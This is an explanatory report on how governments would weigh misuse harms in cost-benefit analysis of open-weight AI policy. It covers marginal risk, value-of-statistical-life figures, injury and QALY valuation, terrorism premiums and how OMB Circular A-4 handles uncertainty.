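# How Governments Value Misuse Harms When They Assess Open-Weight AI Policy

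## What does it mean to put a price on the misuse of an open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Some developers instead keep the parameters on their own machines and sell access. Since 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have had to consider whether the most capable models need different treatment when their developers publish them. Criminals and hospitals can download the parameters equally easily, so a restriction would prevent some harm but would also take something useful away from many legitimate users.

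Cost-benefit analysis is the standard tool officials have for choices of this sort. An analyst lists a policy's costs and benefits and converts as many as possible into money, so that a minister or agency head can compare them. Putting a price on misuse means estimating the monetary value of one of those benefits, the damage that a restriction would prevent.

### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

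A language model computes its answers using a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the developer's software processes huge quantities of text and adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs are close to what the developer wants. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has the files and hardware that can run them can use the model without the data or code used to train it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, uses "open-weight" rather than the more common "open source" because most publicly released frontier models come without their training data.

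When a company keeps its weights, customers reach the model through a web page or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another). Every request passes through the company's computers, so staff can log it, filter it or close the account. They can also change the model quickly if somebody finds a dangerous flaw. A developer who publishes the weights gives up these controls. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, named five properties that set open models apart: more people can access them, users can customise them more freely, users can run them on their own hardware, the developer cannot withdraw them, and the developer cannot easily see or moderate what people do with them.

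The ability to customise a model matters most for misuse. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on new examples, costs far less than training a model from scratch. A hospital can use it to teach a model medical vocabulary, and a fraudster can use it to make a model stop refusing harmful requests. People also get around the safeguards of closed models with carefully worded prompts ("jailbreaking"), but the company running the model can respond.

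A developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out, because files are easy to copy and the copies on users' own disks remain even if a hosting site deletes its own. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B. The French company Mistral AI released that model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point from which anyone could remove it. Licences can forbid harmful uses, but criminals will ignore them.

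Although the release of a model file can't be undone, the law can still reach some uses of it. The largest models need expensive hardware, which is why Tse and colleagues think the misuse risk from frontier open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Many heavy users rent that hardware from commercial data centres, where a takedown request may have some effect.

### Which harms, and which of them leave a bill

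Misuse harm is damage done by people who deliberately use a model to hurt others. The term excludes accidents, such as a badly adapted model giving a patient wrong advice. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven routes to misuse. The discussion below focuses mainly on four kinds of harm, which differ a good deal in how much countable evidence they leave.

Cyberattacks and fraud leave financial records. Attackers can use a model to write convincing phishing emails, produce malicious software or search for flaws in other people's systems. Fraudsters can use one to clone a voice or keep up hundreds of conversations with victims. The losses appear in ransom payments, repair invoices, insurance claims and bank transfers, and in the United States the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center adds up those that victims report. These records are incomplete because many victims never come forward. More importantly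 for open-weight policy, victims can say how much money they lost but usually not whether a model wrote the message, let alone whether it was a model whose weights somebody had downloaded.

Analysts can count the complaints and removal requests that follow when someone makes sexual imagery of a person without their consent, but those counts don't give the harm a monetary value. The harm is mostly humiliation and fear, sometimes with lost work or schooling, and there are no invoices from which to price it.

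Biological and chemical attacks are so rare that an analyst has almost no cases from which to estimate the harm of a model helping with them. The analyst has to assume a probability of an attack and multiply it by a number of deaths. Regulators convert deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which is the total people would pay for small risk reductions that add up to one death avoided. The probability of an attack depends on more than whether a model gives dangerous advice. The model changes the odds at some steps, but, as NTIA pointed out, an attacker still has to make the agent physically, which takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

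Loss data is therefore best for small, frequent harms such as fraud and worst for the harm that could be largest, an epidemic. An analysis that counted only recorded losses would leave out the epidemic.

### The comparison as a formula

The whole calculation fits on one line:

**net benefit of a restriction = effectiveness × expected harm − benefits of openness lost − cost of compliance**

If the result is above zero, the restriction is worth having, at least on the effects the analyst managed to price.

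*Expected harm* is the probability of each harmful outcome times its size, summed over outcomes. In an invented example, open release of a new class of models has, in a given year, a 90% chance of adding $200 million of fraud and a 1-in-10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The fraud contributes $180 million and the catastrophe $100 million, so expected harm is $280 million a year. If a restriction would remove half of this harm, but users would lose $100 million of benefits and compliance would cost $10 million, the restriction's net benefit would be 140 − 100 − 10, or $30 million a year.

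If the catastrophe is ten times less likely, at 1 in 100,000, expected harm falls to $190 million, half of that is $95 million, and the restriction loses $15 million a year. Nobody has data that could tell these two probabilities apart, yet the analyst's choice between them determines whether the restriction shows a net gain or a net loss.

An analyst measures a policy's costs and benefits against a *baseline*, which is a forecast of the world without the policy. *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal rules, advises agencies to include their best guess at how the world will change on its own. For open weights, that means guessing which models developers would release if no government stopped them, how capable those models would be, and how well banks and software companies would be able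 to defend themselves by then.

Much of the misuse in that baseline would happen without further open releases. Scammers predate language models, and some now use closed ones. The formula should therefore count only the *marginal risk*, the risk that open release adds to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. Kapoor and colleagues built their framework for assessing misuse around this idea, and found in early 2024 that most earlier studies had not clearly measured it. NTIA adopted a stricter version. It counted a risk as marginal only if open weights made it larger than closed weights would, if it exceeded what search engines, older software and smaller models already allowed, and if future releases would add it to the risk from weights already in circulation. NTIA's last condition is needed because no rule can recall a file that people already have, so the damage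 done with that file should be left out of the decision.

That reasoning is sound for a single decision but can go wrong over a series of them. If each of ten releases is slightly more dangerous than the one before, each passes because it adds very little risk compared with its predecessor, yet the total increase may be large. NTIA saw part of this problem and cautioned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. An analyst can avoid the problem by assessing a rule for all future releases together rather than each release separately.

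*Effectiveness* is the share of the misuse risk that a restriction would remove. A rule that bound every American developer would still have low effectiveness if comparable weights remained available from developers in other countries, or if thieves stole the restricted ones. A restriction that prevents little of the harm may not be worth its cost, even if the harm is terrible. In the invented example, cutting effectiveness from 50% to 30% alone turns a gain of $30 million into a loss of $26 million.

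The two terms on the other side are also uneven in how easily they can be priced. *Benefits of openness lost* covers everything people do with downloadable weights that they could not do as well through a company's service. Hospitals and banks can keep sensitive data on their own premises. Researchers can study a model's internals, speakers of small languages can adapt it, security teams can run it on their own networks, and smaller firms can build products without depending on a few large suppliers. Some of these benefits have a price, such as the money a firm saves by not paying for API access. The spread of power over AI beyond a handful of companies has no price, though advocates of openness care about it a great deal. A restriction that weakened defenders would also cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent. In American practice this is called a "countervailing risk", and analysts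 should count it too.

*Cost of compliance* is what developers would spend to obey the rule, and an analyst can add the government's enforcement costs to it. This is usually the easiest term to estimate, since companies can say what staff, tests and paperwork cost them. The figure most likely to appear in an analysis is therefore one that counts against restriction.

The formula also leaves out the fact that restricting too late is harder to undo than restricting too early. A government can lift an early restriction and lose only the benefits of the intervening years, but it cannot get weights back once they are released.

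### Three kinds of document, and what each must count

Governments do this weighing in documents of different legal kinds, and the duty to produce numbers depends on the kind.

A **regulatory impact analysis** is a US agency's study of the costs and benefits of a major rule. The requirement comes from *Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton signed in 1993 and which is still the basis of the system. An agency must assess the costs and benefits of any "significant" rule, including rules that raise novel legal or policy issues. It must do a fuller study if the rule may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm such things as a sector, competition, jobs or public safety. (The Biden administration raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, but that figure is now out of date.) The fuller study must quantify benefits and costs "to the extent feasible" and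 compare the rule with reasonable alternatives.

The qualifying phrase gives agencies a lot of latitude. In its primer, OIRA tells them to sort effects into those they can express in money, those they can count but not price, and those they cannot quantify, which they should describe in words. An agency assessing a restriction on weights could therefore state the compliance costs in dollars but describe the main benefit only in words. OIRA also tells agencies to focus on effects on people in the United States and to report effects abroad separately, which suits open weights poorly because the files can cross borders in minutes.

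Agencies generally treat cost-benefit analysis as one input among several, alongside what the statute requires and what the administration wants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* (2024). The order now also covers independent regulators such as the Federal Communications Commission, which used to be exempt. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025), they too must send draft rules for review. The order still does not cover Congress, which could restrict open weights by statute without a cost-benefit analysis.

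An **impact assessment** is the European Commission's or UK government's study of the effects of a proposed policy. In Brussels it usually accompanies a legislative proposal, so the analysis comes earlier than in Washington, before there is a law for an agency to apply. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox 2025* (2025) calls for significant impacts to be assessed qualitatively and, "if possible", quantitatively, with effort proportionate to their likely size. It raises the question of what fundamental rights are worth in money but gives no figure. British departments take a similar approach under the Treasury's Green Book, a manual that calls for monetary values where analysts can reasonably produce them.

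European practice puts more emphasis on quantifying burdens than harms. Under its 2021 "one in, one out" policy, the Commission tries to offset new administrative burdens by removing old ones. Burdens are hard to offset without measuring them, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) noted that the policy emphasizes quantification. The Commission is now changing this system, and in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* (2026) it promised more impact assessments with a narrower focus on key effects, but kept the option to depart from some of the standards in cases of extreme urgency.

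A **policy report to the president** carries no general duty to quantify anything. Executive Order 12866 applies to regulatory actions, meaning substantive steps that issue a rule or that an agency expects to lead to one, and on an ordinary reading an advisory report does not count as a regulatory action. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for such a report on open-weight models, covering potential benefits, risks and implications along with policy recommendations, but did not ask for figures. The following February, NTIA (2024) opened a public consultation to gather material for it. The report described quantifying the marginal risks and benefits as "extremely difficult".

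## How do regulators turn deaths and other losses into money?

American agencies have priced risks to life for decades in rules on car safety, air pollution and food, and an analyst could use the same method for deaths from AI misuse. The analyst would multiply the expected number of deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL), add separate amounts for injuries, damaged property and lost business, and describe other losses in words. The main difficulty is that most of the evidence behind the official values comes from ordinary accidents at work, which have little in common with a deliberate attack.

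### Where the ten million dollars comes from

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the idea with an example in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation*. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $100, on average, to cut their own risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. Across the whole group, a cut of that size means one fewer death on average. The group would pay 100,000 × $100 for it, so the VSL is $10 million. The same figure follows from a single person's choice:

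**VSL = willingness to pay ÷ reduction in risk = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million**

The $10 million in the example doesn't measure what anyone would accept in exchange for dying, or what they would pay to save a particular person from certain death. The public misreads "value of a statistical life" often enough that EPA proposed replacing it with "value of mortality risk reduction", which it would report in units such as dollars per one-in-a-million chance of dying. In those units, the example's figure is $10 per person for each one-in-a-million reduction in risk, which sounds less like the price of a person's life but gives the same total.

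Analysts in the 1960s and 1970s used a cruder method, valuing a death at the victim's lost future earnings, so a pensioner's death was valued at almost nothing. The Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) says many people thought this understated the loss, since families don't value their members mainly for their pay. Analysts have since replaced lost earnings with willingness to pay.

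### Wages, surveys and what is wrong with each

A small reduction in the risk of death has no market price, so economists have to infer one. Most official values are based on wage studies. In the simplest case, two jobs are identical except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more a year. Workers who are just willing to take the riskier job are trading risk for money at a rate of $10 million per statistical life. Real jobs also differ in skill, comfort, location and the chance of lesser injuries, so researchers use statistical methods to isolate the extra pay for the risk of death.

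The method assumes that workers know the risks of their jobs. If roofers underestimate the chance of a fatal fall, they will accept too small a premium and the VSL will be too low, while overestimating it will make the VSL too high. The Department of Transportation points out that experienced workers may know the risks at their own site better than researchers who use industry averages. People who take dangerous jobs may also mind danger less than most, which would make the VSL too low for everyone else.

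Results also depend on which studies an agency accepts. When the Department of Transportation recalculated the value it places on preventing a death in 2013, it found 15 wage studies that used a newer and more complete federal count of workplace deaths. It kept nine, whose estimates ran from about $7 million to $13 million in 2012 dollars, and averaged them to get $9.1 million. Two of the six it dropped gave values of about $22 million and $36 million, which the department considered implausibly high. Excluding those two is easy to defend, but it was still a judgement, and including them would have raised the average by more than a third, to $12.7 million. The nine studies are also less independent than their number suggests, because the economist W. Kip Viscusi wrote or co-wrote six of them and sat on the expert panel that advised the department.

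Surveys are the main alternative. Researchers describe a hypothetical risk and ask people what they would pay to reduce it. They can ask about risks that no labour market covers, including terrorism, and can tell everyone the same odds. But respondents are spending imaginary money, and they often give little weight to the size of the risk. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk should pay about $200 to remove one twice as large. If they answer $100 both times, the first answer implies a VSL of $10 million and the second a VSL of $5 million, and the researcher has no obvious way to choose between them.

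Agencies then apply these values to quite different risks, a practice economists call benefit transfer. In its guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024) says that a VSL should ideally be estimated for the people a policy affects and the type of risk it reduces, but that time and resources rarely allow this. An analyst valuing deaths from an AI-assisted chemical attack would face the same limits, and would probably use a VSL estimated from the wages of miners and construction workers.

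### Keeping the value up to date

Agencies seldom go back to the underlying studies. Between reviews they adjust an old VSL for inflation and for growth in real incomes, since people with more money will pay more for safety. The Department of Transportation uses this formula:

**VSL(new) = VSL(old) × (P(new) ÷ P(old)) × (I(new) ÷ I(old))^ε**

P is a consumer price index, I is real earnings, and ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which the VSL rises when real income rises by 1%. From 2012 to 2015, American prices rose by 3.23% and real earnings by 1.79%. With an elasticity of 1, the 2015 VSL is $9.14 million × 1.0323 × 1.0179, or $9.6 million.

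The elasticity is the least certain input. The department used 0.55 until 2013, when newer research put it at about 1.4. It then chose 1.0 as a moderate figure to use until the literature became clearer. The choice makes little difference over three years of slow wage growth, but the difference grows over decades.

*Updating Value per Statistical Life (VSL) Estimates for Inflation* (Robinson, Baxter and Raich, 2021) sets out much the same procedure for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), again with an elasticity of 1. It adds a step for deaths that a rule would prevent in later years. The analyst excludes future inflation but keeps raising the VSL in line with expected growth in real income. Before discounting, a life saved in ten years therefore has a higher value than one saved today.

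### The current official figures

The March 2026 version of the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a VSL of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The 2023 figure, $13.2 million, still circulates widely. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million for deaths in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million. It is reassuring that the two departments arrive at nearly the same number, since HHS started from a different review of the research, but the HHS range is wide, with a high estimate more than three times the low one.

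EPA still recommends valuing a statistical life at $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. Consumer price inflation alone brings that to nearly $12 million today. EPA took the value from an early-1990s review of 26 estimates, so the underlying studies are old.

An analyst in London or Brussels could not simply convert these figures into pounds or euros, because willingness to pay depends on income. In a hypothetical country where earnings are 30% below the American level, the HHS central value would fall to $9.9 million with an income elasticity of 1, to $11.6 million with the Department of Transportation's old elasticity of 0.55, and to $8.4 million with 1.44, the main estimate in the newer research. Because model files and the harms from their misuse can easily cross borders, the analyst would also have to decide whether a death abroad should count for less when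 the victim's country is poorer. Within the United States, agencies have avoided that question by using one value for rich and poor alike.

Having an official VSL doesn't oblige an agency to use it. In January 2026 EPA announced a deregulatory action on air pollution standards and said it would stop putting money values on certain health effects of ozone and fine particles, because the estimates were too uncertain. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) says this gives those effects no monetary value at all. Krupnick, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, argued against the decision in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. EPA's reasoning would apply even more strongly to harms from open weights, because researchers have studied the link between air pollution and death for decades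 and have nothing comparable for the link between downloadable weights and attacks.

### Injuries, illness and wasted time

Most attacks injure more people than they kill. Ideally an analyst would know what people would pay to avoid each kind of injury, but such estimates exist mainly for an average injury that costs somebody a day's work. The Department of Transportation therefore sorts injuries into six levels of severity and values each as a fraction of a VSL. The fractions come from research on how much of a healthy remaining life a victim of each kind of injury loses. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, still uses the same fractions. At the current VSL of $14.2 million they give these amounts:

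| Severity of injury | Fraction of VSL | Value per person |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 |
| Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 |
| Serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million |
| Severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million |
| Critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million |
| Unsurvivable | 1.000 | $14.2 million |

A person with several injuries counts once, at the level of the worst injury. The fractions cover pain and lost quality of life, and FMCSA adds medical bills, lost productivity, legal costs, emergency services and property damage. It estimates that the average fatal truck or bus crash costs $15.2 million in 2023 dollars, compared with a VSL of $13.2 million for that year.

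These fractions suit a bombing or an attack on a rail signalling system but not a poisoning or an infection, for which HHS uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by how healthy the person is during it. A year in perfect health counts as 1 QALY, and a year at half that quality counts as 0.5. To get a dollar value per QALY, HHS divides the VSL by the number of QALYs an average 40-year-old has left. With future years discounted at 3%, that number is 19.5, which gives Kearsley $726,000 per QALY. If a toxin lowered someone's quality of life by 0.2 for six months, the loss would be 0.1 QALYs, or about $73,000.

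At a discount rate of 7%, the value per QALY rises to $1,205,000. Heavier discounting reduces the number of years over which the analyst spreads the same VSL, so each year is worth more, even though discounting normally shrinks future benefits. The choice of discount rate alone can therefore raise the monetary value assigned to an illness by two-thirds.

HHS also values people's unpaid time at $20.27 an hour, based on the median after-tax wage. It intended this figure for tasks like filling in government forms, but the hours a fraud victim spends on the phone to banks are a similar kind of loss.

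### Property, business and the wider economy

Stolen money and repair bills need no conversion, although nobody has a reliable total for cybercrime worldwide. Indirect losses are harder to estimate and can be much larger. In *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) collected estimates for several attacks and put the full cost of the September 11, 2001 attacks at about $200 billion, which they consider fair if somewhat high. Loss of life accounts for $20 billion and physical damage for $30 billion. Most of the rest is lost economic output, as people stopped flying and businesses closed.

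The number of deaths is a poor guide to an attack's total cost. A gunman killed 13 people at the Fort Hood army base in Texas in 2009, and Mueller and Stewart put the loss at about $100 million, nearly all of it from deaths and injuries. The Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 killed three people but cost roughly $500 million, because the bombers were at large for nearly four days and much of the city's business stopped. An estimate of the damage from AI misuse could therefore be far too low if it only multiplied deaths by a VSL.

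### Is a death from terrorism worth twice as much?

Unlike workers, who choose their jobs and have some control over the dangers, victims of terrorism have no choice or control over the risk. Many people also dread this kind of death more. The Department of Homeland Security needed to know whether its rules should use a higher VSL for these reasons. A contract with one of its agencies partly funded the research for *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010).

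They first took a base value from one of Viscusi's wage studies, because terrorist attacks, like accidents at work, often kill working-age adults quickly. They updated the study's estimate to $6.5 million in 2008 dollars, with a 95% confidence interval from $5.1 million to $8.2 million. They then reviewed 15 surveys from the United States and other rich countries to see whether people put a higher value on avoiding deaths that are dreaded or whose probability is unclear.

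Most of the surveys found a difference of less than a factor of two, and several found none. A few found much larger premiums. In a Japanese survey, people valued a death from a nuclear power disaster at 60 times a death from the ordinary running of fossil fuel plants. Robinson and colleagues did not trust that result, because the respondents seemed to have ignored how unlikely the disaster was. Three surveys dealt with ambiguity, meaning disagreement or ignorance about the odds, and suggested that it might raise values by a factor of two or less. Robinson and colleagues concluded that a death from terrorism might warrant a higher value, "perhaps by a factor of two at most".

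Only one of the 15 surveys asked about terrorism. Viscusi reminded 1,108 Americans of the death toll of September 11 and had them choose between two policies of equal cost, one preventing deaths from terrorism and the other deaths on the roads. They valued preventing either kind of death about equally, and about twice as much as preventing deaths from natural disasters. So the most relevant study found no premium over traffic accidents, and the case for doubling comes from surveys about trains, cancer, nuclear waste and contaminated food.

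Mueller and Stewart would value each death at the ordinary VSL, as other agencies do, and then add the economic, social and psychological effects of an attack case by case. They describe the Homeland Security research as recommending a doubled value, which is firmer than what Robinson and colleagues wrote, but their objection doesn't depend on that. Fear varies a great deal between attacks. The Fort Hood shooting seems to have caused little public anxiety, so a fixed multiplier would have counted fear that did not occur. An analyst who doubles the VSL and also adds a separate sum for public fear may count the same fear twice. Robinson and colleagues partly agree, since they too think general anxiety belongs in a separate entry.

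The deeper disagreement is about whether governments should give any extra weight to deaths the public especially dreads. Cost-benefit analysis normally treats people as the best judges of their own welfare, so a stronger wish to avoid one kind of death counts like any other preference. Mueller and Stewart think officials should be roughly risk-neutral, which means treating a 1-in-10 chance of 100 deaths as no worse than ten certain deaths. Money spent on frightening risks can't be spent on less frightening ones where it would save more people. An earlier paper by Stewart and Mueller, *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending*, estimated that the increase in federal homeland security spending after 2001 cost between $64 million and $600 million for each life it saved, when regulators usually regarded $1 million to $10 million as reasonable.

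Both positions are partly right, because dread can persist when people know the true odds or come from overestimating them. The first kind is a real harm to the people who feel it, but the second is a mistake, and doubling the VSL would build that mistake into the analysis. The surveys don't reliably distinguish between the two. With evidence this thin, the ordinary VSL is the better central value, and the doubled one belongs in a sensitivity test. American agencies have also been reluctant to adjust the VSL for particular groups or risks. The consumer product safety regulator had doubled it for children, but has gone back to one value for all ages, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

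The premium matters more when deaths account for more of an attack's damage. For September 11, doubling the value of the lives lost would raise the total from $200 billion to $220 billion. In Homeland Security's analysis of a rule on travel documents, deaths made up between 52% and 66% of the estimated damage, so doubling their value would have raised the total by the same percentages. The department usually calculated how much a rule would have to reduce risk to justify its cost (a break-even analysis), and a higher VSL makes the required reduction smaller. For a pathogen release that killed many people and damaged little property, doubling the value of the lives lost would nearly double the total. The arguments for a premium also apply best to this kind of misuse, because the risk is new, involuntary and frightening, and experts disagree about the odds.

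### Why the method strains when many people die at once

Regulators who use a constant VSL assume that willingness to pay rises in proportion to risk. The Department of Transportation warns that this assumption fails, and a constant VSL is inappropriate, once the payment becomes a substantial part of a person's income.

That limit applies to the size of each person's risk, not the number of deaths. Suppose an epidemic would kill 1% of the 340 million people in the United States, and open release of some model creates a 1-in-10,000 chance of it each year. Each person's added risk of death is one in a million per year. At a VSL of $14.2 million, each person would pay $14.20 a year to remove that risk, or about $4.8 billion for the whole country. This calculation stays within the limit because each person's risk is small, even though the epidemic would kill 3.4 million people.

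Now suppose the epidemic is certain to come without government action. Each person faces a 1% risk of dying, and the same VSL implies a payment of $142,000, more than most Americans earn in a year. The total is $48 trillion, which cannot measure what people could pay because it is more than the US economy produces in a year.

Even the $4.8 billion leaves out a good deal. An analyst would get the same figure for a hazard that kills 340 unconnected people every year. A country can absorb 340 scattered deaths a year without its hospitals filling up or its food deliveries stopping, but it could not absorb 3.4 million deaths in a few months the same way. An analyst can add lost output separately, as Mueller and Stewart did for September 11, but that attack killed about 3,000 people and is a poor guide to an event a thousand times larger. Risk neutrality makes sense for a government that can spread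 a loss over a large population and many years, but some losses are too big to spread, so the case for it is also weaker here.

The VSL also measures what people would pay to protect themselves. Many would pay more for a measure that protected others too, as EPA acknowledges, and in an epidemic a person could lose a whole family at once. A value based on workers' choices between jobs leaves out what they would pay to protect their families and others, and it includes nothing for people not yet born.

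Surveys might in principle measure an aversion to mass death, but they have not settled the question. One British transport safety survey, reviewed by Robinson and colleagues, compared accidents of different sizes and found little sign that people valued lives more highly when many were lost together. Its researchers thought respondents might have doubted that any programme could prevent rare disasters. Transport accidents are also very different from epidemics. People who give almost the same answer for a 1-in-100,000 risk as for one twice as large are unlikely to give meaningful answers about a one-in-a-million risk.

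The usual multiplication gives a reasonable starting estimate of the loss from a mass-casualty attack when each person's risk is tiny. The estimate is probably too low, but nobody knows by how much.

### Harms without an accepted price

Some of the most common kinds of misuse kill nobody and take no money. For sexual imagery made without consent, an analyst could count the hours a victim spends getting the images taken down, and 30 hours would be worth about $608 at the HHS rate. If the victim became depressed, the analyst could add the lost QALYs. Neither amount would include the violation itself, which is the reason most people want the law to prevent such imagery.

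Researchers could ask people what they would pay to avoid the risk of becoming a victim, as they already do for cancer and train crashes. The answers would be hard to use because the question implies that people should have to pay to keep something they already have a right to. A more suitable question is how much compensation they would accept to give up that right. Robinson and colleagues note that economic theory allows this approach, but analysts use such figures less often because they are difficult to measure. Many respondents would presumably refuse to name a sum.

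Loss of trust is also hard to value, because trust has no market price. If voters stop believing genuine recordings because convincing fakes are everywhere, everyone loses, including people who never saw a fake, and no one can buy a private supply of trustworthy evidence. Regulators can measure what newsrooms and banks spend on checking identities and recordings, but that is the cost of coping with the problem rather than the value of what people have lost.

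Homeland Security had the same difficulty with public fear, civil liberties and the fairness of its own rules. Robinson and colleagues list these among the effects that officials often had to weigh without numbers. Such effects can appear on both sides of a decision about open weights. Fake imagery harms people's dignity, while a restriction on publishing weights would limit what researchers and developers may share. Converting everything into money also hides who bears the harm. EPA cautions that a cost-benefit test ignores who gains and who loses, so a harm counts the same whether it falls almost entirely on one group or evenly on everyone.

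## What do official rules say about harms that are improbable, enormous or hard to estimate?

US federal analysts turn to Circular A-4, the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) manual on regulatory analysis, when they can't put a price on an effect or a probability on an attack. OMB issued the circular in September 2003, replaced it in November 2023 and restored the 2003 text in February 2025, so the 2003 version would apply to a rule on open weights today. Under that version, agencies can't ignore a harm because it is unlikely or hard to estimate, but they have a lot of choice about how to count it.

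### What the 2003 Circular asks for

The Circular calls for more analysis of uncertainty when more is at stake. For most significant rules, an agency can vary its main assumptions and show how the result changes (a sensitivity analysis). If a rule would have economic effects of $1 billion or more a year, the agency should present a formal quantitative analysis. This usually means giving each uncertain input a range of values with probabilities and calculating the resulting spread of net benefits. Where the science is too uncertain for that, the agency may present a few scenarios without saying how likely each one is. A restriction on the most capable open models could easily reach the $1 billion threshold. The Circular would then call for probabilities, but for a biological attack the agency would probably have to use scenarios instead.

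The Circular discourages agencies from relying on worst cases. A worst case leaves out the other possible outcomes, and nobody can calculate an expected value from it. If an agency described an AI-assisted epidemic that killed millions of people but didn't indicate how likely it was, it would be following the advice on scenarios but giving OMB's reviewers very little to weigh against the costs.

When uncertainty could change the conclusion, the Circular advises agencies to consider more research before they regulate, especially if a rule would require large or irreversible investments. An agency that goes ahead anyway should explain why the losses from waiting, including any harm to the public, would outweigh the value of the new information. This advice suits a rule that requires power plants to install expensive filters. With open weights, the irreversible step is usually the release, so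 an agency that waits for better evidence may act too late to affect it. An analyst could make that argument under the 2003 text, but it mentions irreversibility mainly as a reason to be careful about regulating.

When the agency cannot quantify an effect, it should describe the effect, explain why it could not quantify it and say how much it matters. If the unquantified effects are likely to be important, the agency should also carry out a "threshold" or break-even analysis to work out how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost.

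Daniel Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks this guidance is weakest under "deep uncertainty", when analysts can't confidently put probabilities on the outcomes. Farber's examples include runaway AI, climate tipping points and pandemics caused by new viruses. In Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), Farber agrees with the Circular that scenarios are useful, but calls its advice vague and doubts that it was state of the art even in 2003. Farber also concedes that decision science has no agreed method for uncertain catastrophes. The post proposes borrowing from the federal rules on environmental impact statements, which for decades required agencies to consider unlikely catastrophic effects as long as credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. The White House withdrew those rules in 2025.

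In 2026, EPA stopped assigning dollar values to some health effects of air pollution, citing uncertainty, which shows how much freedom agencies have in practice. Under the Circular, an agency should usually give a range when an estimate is uncertain and do a threshold analysis when it has no estimate. An agency that drops the number and does neither is following the Circular only loosely.

### What the 2023 version changed

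The revised Circular ran to more than 90 pages. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2023) reviews the April draft and the November text section by section, and several of the changes it describes would have affected an analysis of open weights.

OMB's final text told agencies to carry an analysis far enough into the future to capture every cost and benefit that could affect the decision. The draft had also stressed that agencies should count what a catastrophe would do to future generations, according to *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis*, a commentary that encouraged readers to send OMB their views. The draft told agencies to include "important" effects that were "likely" to result from a rule. LawAI, a law and AI think tank, wanted OMB to make clear that these words covered potential catastrophes. Otherwise, an agency could have left out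 an epidemic because it was unlikely.

OMB also gave analysts more room to account for risk aversion. Analysts normally value an uncertain loss at its average, but most people would pay more than that to avoid a loss that could ruin them. The amount they would pay is the *certainty equivalent*. Suppose someone with an income of $60,000 a year has a 1% chance of losing half of it. The expected loss is $300, and how much more than that the person would pay to avoid the risk depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as income rises. The 2023 Circular used an elasticity of 1.4 to measure this when weighting benefits to rich and poor. With that elasticity, the certainty equivalent is about $477, or 59% above the expected loss. For a 1% chance of losing only $600, the expected loss is $6.00 and the certainty equivalent is about $6.04. Risk aversion therefore adds almost nothing to the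 value of preventing small frauds but could add a lot to the value of preventing a catastrophe.

The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Circular A–4 Comment Letter* (2023) welcomed the draft's use of certainty equivalents because they account for the benefit of avoiding bad outcomes. The Manhattan Institute's *Comment Letter Proposed Revisions to Circular A-4 Regulatory Analysis* called them highly impractical and said agencies rarely produce them. It asked OMB to develop worked examples first and to keep the 2003 requirement for a formal uncertainty analysis. The practical objection is serious for open weights, because an analyst needs the probabilities of the outcomes before adjusting for risk aversion, and nobody has those probabilities.

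Discounting changed more visibly. Under the 2003 Circular, agencies calculate their results twice, at 3% and 7% a year. The 3% rate approximates how people trade present against future consumption, and the 7% rate is the before-tax return on private capital. Febrizio and colleagues record that the April draft proposed a single default rate of 1.7%, which OMB raised to 2% in the final version. For effects more than 50 years away, the rate declined in steps, eventually to 1.1%. Several experts who reviewed the draft for OMB objected to a single rate. *Ignored Peer Consensus on A-4* (Blomquist, 2024) collects their comments, including the legal scholar Cary Coglianese's warning that a single rate would convey "a false sense of precision".

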